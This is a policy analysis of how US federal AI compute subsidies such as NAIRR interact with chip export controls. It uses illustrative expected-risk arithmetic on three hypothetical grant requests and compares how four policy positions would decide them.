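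The committee's chairman has proposed the SAFE Research Act, which would deny federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with institutions that are controlled by a foreign adversary and pose a security risk. The rule would be simple to state and would catch risks that self-reporting misses. It would also end some harmless projects, and American scientists would learn less about what their Chinese colleagues are doing.

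Security standards cost institutions money even when they exclude nobody. Since January 2025, researchers who want NIH's controlled genomic data have had to attest that their institution's computers meet a federal cybersecurity standard. COGR, an association of research universities, describes this standard as much stricter than NIH's earlier guidance. If a compliant system cost $200,000 a year to run, a large university with 40 projects would pay $5,000 per project, while a small college with one project would pay the full $200,000. AMIA asked NIH to avoid rigid security standards that burden institutions with few resources.

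Stricter safeguards could therefore push out the newcomers that access programmes are meant to reach, while established laboratories absorb the cost. A shared enclave, such as the secure zone once planned for NAIRR, would avoid much of this problem because one system could serve hundreds of colleges.

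## How subsidies and controls are weighed together

A shared enclave would also give the government one place to enforce its security conditions. Recent federal strategy documents cover both access and control, but decisions on individual grants and chip sales still seem to happen in different offices.

### What the strategy documents say

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 covers both subsidies and controls. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a policy archive's copy of the text, lists the proposals for NAIRR under the heading on open-source and open-weight models. The reasoning is that academics often need a model's weights and training data to do rigorous experiments. The administration also hopes that American open models will become a standard in business and research worldwide, but it leaves the decision to release a model to the developer.

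The plan also tries to make computing easier for academics to buy. Buying a lot of it usually requires a long contract with a large cloud company, which few universities can afford. The plan proposes that NAIRR, the White House science office and the Commerce Department's standards agency help create spot and forward markets for computing, like those for commodities. In a forward market, a university could agree in October on the price of 10,000 GPU hours to use in March.

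Chip controls come in a later part of the plan, alongside a programme to sell allies complete packages of American hardware, models and software. The administration wants allies to adopt US controls too, and mentions tariffs as a way to press those that don't. So it wants AI capability to spread to Americans and their allies but not to adversaries, although open-weight models are available to all of them.

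On 21 July 2026, the White House published a report on science policy and a memorandum on research budgets. Kratsios (2026), in *Science*, argues that academics need new partnerships that give them "access to frontier-scale resources". Without these, he expects basic AI research to wither and American leadership to depend on too few institutions. He also accepts that competitors will get the new tools of discovery, which will probably shrink the advantage a country gains from excellent science alone. In response, he proposes turning discoveries into products faster at home. This is fairly close to the case for accepting diffusion, but he also treats control of the chip supply chain as a source of lasting power.

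The memorandum *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026) tells federal agencies what to favour in their fiscal 2028 budgets. It calls for easier access to advanced computing, especially for students, individual researchers and small teams. It also calls for federal computing resources that companies don't sell, such as highly secure data centres for sensitive research. Agencies are asked to develop scientific foundation models, which are large models trained on data from one field and adaptable to many tasks within it. The government would share these models with the research community. The memorandum contains no instructions on export controls or open-weight release.

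### Who makes the decisions

NAIRR's reviewers and resource providers decide which American projects get its computing, while BIS decides which chips may go abroad. BIS announced the November rule on remote access as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. The rule did not come from the science agencies or, apparently, from BIS. WilmerHale reads the announcement's wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

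Several federal bodies work both to widen access to AI and to control its spread. Under the Action Plan, the White House science office helps build the market for computing and explores ways for chips to confirm their location. The Commerce Department does both of these too, and it also runs BIS and tests frontier models for national-security risks through CAISI. NSF, which runs the NAIRR pilot, and the Department of Energy, which runs the Genesis Mission, have a smaller role in controls. The plan lists them among the agencies that coordinate on protecting technology, including in basic research and higher education, and Commerce and the State Department lead that work.

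Any of these bodies could assess how a subsidy affects the spread of a capability. But CAISI tests models, not allocations, and NAIRR's published review criteria don't include diffusion. Some office may make such assessments without publishing them. On the public evidence, science and trade agencies follow a common strategy but decide individual cases separately.

The budget memorandum asks for part of the reasoning that a joint assessment would need. Agencies that want to expand later-stage development substantially have to explain why the work wouldn't happen without federal money. Kratsios and Vought also ask for data systems that track both grant winners and applicants who narrowly missed. NAIRR could use such a system to find out whether its allocations add anything. The memorandum also asks agencies to weigh the benefits of a new oversight rule against the burden on researchers. Following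 this guidance would show an agency whether a subsidy adds benefit and whether a safeguard adds to the burden on researchers, but not whether the subsidy adds risk.

Congress also handles subsidies and controls separately. The House Science Committee handled the CREATE AI Act, while supporters of chip controls are trying to add them to the annual defence bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that House leaders of both parties favour adding chip restrictions. One candidate is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would stop companies for good from selling China the most powerful chips or letting Chinese customers use them remotely. A select committee on AI could consider subsidies and controls together, but some incoming committee leaders are reportedly lobbying against creating one to protect their jurisdictions.

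### An accounting for a single grant

The accounting that follows is devised here as an illustration and is not an official method. It puts the added risk of a grant at

added risk = N × q × H

A grant is worth making if B, the value of the research and defence that wouldn't happen without it, is larger than the added risk. That risk depends on N, the number of recipients who couldn't otherwise have reached the capability; q, the chance that the capability passes from any one of them to somebody who would misuse it; and H, the harm if that happens.

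Suppose ten laboratories get access to a capability they could not have reached alone, each has a 2% chance of leaking it, and a leak would do $50 million of damage. The expected damage is 10 × 0.02 × $50 million, or $10 million. This figure is too high if a single leak would make the capability public, because a second leak would then add little damage. If leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^N, where q is each laboratory's chance of leaking and N is the number of laboratories. That chance is about 18% for ten laboratories and 87% for a hundred.

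H depends partly on how soon criminals could get an equally good model anyway. If they will be able to download one in four months, a leak today gives them at most a four-month start, though anything they steal or destroy in that time may be lost permanently.

The accounting is more useful for finding which estimate matters in a particular case than as a measurement. All three of the estimates it multiplies are guesses, and nobody can estimate H with much confidence for a rare disaster.

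### Three requests

The Ohio researcher's request for 700 GPU hours is easy to assess. Anyone who wanted to misuse an open-weight model could download the same one and rent the same computing for about $2,100, so N is close to zero. B can still be worthwhile, because many academics have no budget for cloud computing, and a sum that small can stop a doctoral student's work. The answer would change if she added hazardous data that few other people have, because she might then be the first to reach a new capability, and NAIRR would expect her to publish it.

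Suppose a university asks for 50,000 H100 hours to train a model that designs viral proteins, and plans to release the weights. The computing would cost about $150,000 commercially, so the data and the people who understand it are probably scarcer. N may be only one, but anyone can get the model once the weights are released. The decision depends on what the model can do that public models can't.

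Some invented numbers show why "fund it or refuse it" is too crude a choice here. Say that open release would produce $20 million of useful research, and that misuse would cause $10 billion of harm. Release is then worthwhile if the chance that it leads to such misuse is below 0.2%, or one in 500. Now suppose the university could instead host the model on a controlled service, which would keep 80% of the benefit and remove 90% of the risk. If p is the chance of misuse after open release, hosting is the better choice when

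$16 million − 0.1 × p × $10 billion > $20 million − p × $10 billion.

This holds whenever p is above about 0.044%, or one in 2,250. When p is between one in 2,250 and one in 500, open release would do more good than harm but would still be the wrong decision. The result excludes the cost of running the service, which could be large for one university.

Federal policy both supports and constrains this request. Biotechnology is one of the fields in which Kratsios and Vought want shared foundation models. But the Action Plan also proposes that every institution with federal research funding be required to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. Agencies would enforce this rather than rely on institutions' assurances. Screening lowers H because it makes it harder for someone with a dangerous design to produce it physically. The requirement also attaches a security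 condition directly to a subsidy, but anyone without federal money could ignore it, so its effect depends on how many suppliers and other countries adopt the same checks.

The third request comes from a university laboratory that looks for flaws in hospital software. It wants four months of access to a frontier model such as Mythos 5.1, whose weights stay with the company. N is one, and q is low because the company can watch for misuse. Someone could still steal an account, or a member of the team could publish a working attack too early. H is also limited in time, because open-weight models have recently been about four to seven months behind frontier models on hacking.

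In this case, most of the harm comes from delay. Suppose the laboratory would find 20 serious flaws a month, and attackers will have an equal tool in four months. If a review takes three of those months, the laboratory will find 20 flaws in that time instead of 80. Refusing the request wouldn't stop attackers from getting the tool, so a reviewer who considers only the risk of approval would get this case wrong.

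### How the four positions would decide

The decisions in this table are inferences from each position's arguments. Each comes with the fact that would probably reverse it.

| Position | Fine-tuning at a small university | Training and releasing the biological model | Frontier access for the cyber-defence laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide public access | Approve, unless the team already has enough computing and another applicant has none | Approve with open release, unless tests find a dangerous ability that no public model has | Approve, unless the company can block publication of the findings |
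| Conditional access | Approve after a short form, unless the team adds hazardous data | Approve the training but host the model, unless tests find no dangerous gain over public models | Approve with vetting and logs, unless the laboratory can't protect its accounts |
| Limits on compute | Approve, unless the computing would really serve a company that the export rules restrict | Approve the training but oppose release, unless rivals could cheaply train the same model | Approve, unless a rival could use the access to copy the model |
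| Accepting diffusion | Approve, unless nobody would learn anything reusable from the project | Approve, with release after a delay for defenders to prepare, unless no defence is likely | Approve at once, unless the laboratory has no way to get flaws fixed |

All four would approve the first and third requests, though supporters of wide access would also ask why only one laboratory gets the frontier model. They disagree about releasing the biological model, and much of that disagreement depends on how it compares with public models when tested on dangerous tasks. If it does no better, supporters of conditional access have little reason to keep it on a controlled service. Rivals would already have the capability, so supporters of limiting compute would have no strong objection to release, and defenders wouldn't need a delay. If it does much better, some supporters of wide access might agree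 to hold back the weights.

A modest gain, between those two results, would leave them divided. Someone who thinks that nearly all virologists are trustworthy and that small colleges will never get good service from a hosted model could still favour release. The test would at least narrow the argument to those two questions.

If a dangerous model needs little compute, supporters of compute limits would have to rely on controls over data or synthetic DNA, which brings their position close to that of people who support conditional access.

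### Where the policies support each other

Chip controls can give defenders more time, and access programmes help them use it. Suppose a laboratory needs three months to get approval and start work. If an open-weight model catches up after four months, the laboratory has a one-month lead over attackers. If tighter controls stretched the gap to nine months, as one forecast suggested they might, the lead would be six months. Slightly more than doubling the gap would therefore make the lead six times as long. Without an access programme, the extra time would help only the laboratories that already had the model.

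The two policies also offset each other's weaknesses in international competition. Controls might keep American companies ahead, but without subsidies the country's research could stay in the hands of a few of them, which is the narrow base that Kratsios worries about. Subsidies alone wouldn't stop a rich foreign developer from buying more of the same chips. Because the controls don't affect domestic allocations, a government can expand either policy without directly undercutting the other.

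Subsidies and controls also involve some of the same practical work. A university that runs a subsidised supercomputer knows where the chips are and which accounts use them. BIS wants similar information about machines in Malaysia, but has to rely on sellers and data centres to collect it. After the Action Plan raised the idea of checking chips' locations, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are, according to Lau and colleagues. If the method works there, a public computing centre could presumably use it too.

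### Where they conflict

Subsidies and controls conflict most obviously over open release. A Chinese company that rents computing power just under the November threshold would need about 240 days to train a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. If a federally supported American project trains such a model and publishes the weights, the company can skip that training and use its computing power to adapt the model.

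At present this probably helps Chinese developers very little, because they already make the best open-weight models. The conflict would become serious if America had the leading open models, as the administration wants, because each release would then save rivals some of the computing that BIS is trying to deny them. Supporters of open models can answer that the gain in American influence would be worth it, since the world would otherwise build on Chinese models. That may be right for most models, but it is a poor reason to release one with a dangerous ability that no other published model has.

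Foreign collaborators are a second source of trouble. Kratsios and Vought want agencies to favour projects with non-federal funding, including from international partners. A foreign university that pays part of the cost will presumably expect to share the results and perhaps the machines. Yet the November rule requires licences for chips going to countries such as Singapore and Brazil. A laboratory in São Paulo could help to pay for an American project and co-author its papers, then have to wait for a licence to import the chips it needs to continue the work at home. In their memorandum, Kratsios and Vought also tell agencies to select the best Americans for training programmes, whereas NAIRR requires citizenship for only a few resources. An agency could follow both policies, but a foreign student might then be able to use a subsidised computer and unable to get the fellowship that would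 pay her to use it.

Britain and the European Union attach different security conditions to the computing they subsidise. In 2025, the British conditions mostly concerned people and partnerships. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, expected the institutions it supports to check their foreign partners, and the Academic Technology Approval Scheme required people from many countries to get government clearance before postgraduate study or research in sensitive fields. EuroHPC, which provides supercomputers for the EU and participating countries, mainly considered where an applicant's organisation was based and emphasised civil uses. A Chinese doctoral student might therefore have needed clearance for research in Bristol but qualified for a European machine through a university in Barcelona, subject to Spanish rules. Neither kind of condition would settle whether to release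 the biological model, because that depends on what the model can do.

Chips are scarce. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, according to licensing records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. That is about 650 times the number of chips in NAIRR's five newer systems. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

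Lack of money limits NAIRR's access to chips more than sales to China do. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the entire $35 million award for its operations centre would buy fewer than 1,200 chips, and the award isn't for buying chips. H200 sellers have to show that production for China won't reduce supply to American customers, but those customers include large cloud companies, which can outbid any university. Tighter export controls would therefore help universities only if they lowered prices a great deal, or if Congress also gave universities money to buy hardware.

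The proposed market for computing could stretch a small budget further, but it could also weaken the controls somewhat. GPU hours are harder to trace to their final user when several brokers have bought and resold them, and BIS now expects foreign data centres that serve restricted companies to trace their users. Requiring every buyer to register with the data centre before running a job could reduce this problem, but it would add some paperwork for the small teams the market is supposed to help.

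Nvidia presents a different problem because it has pledged $1 billion to the Genesis Mission and is also the company whose sales BIS restricts most. A government that needs a supplier's donations may be reluctant to regulate it, as AI Now warned in 2021. There is some protection now because the Department of Energy receives the pledge and the Commerce Department issues the licences. A single body with power over both could better weigh a subsidy against a control, but Nvidia would also have more reason to lobby it.
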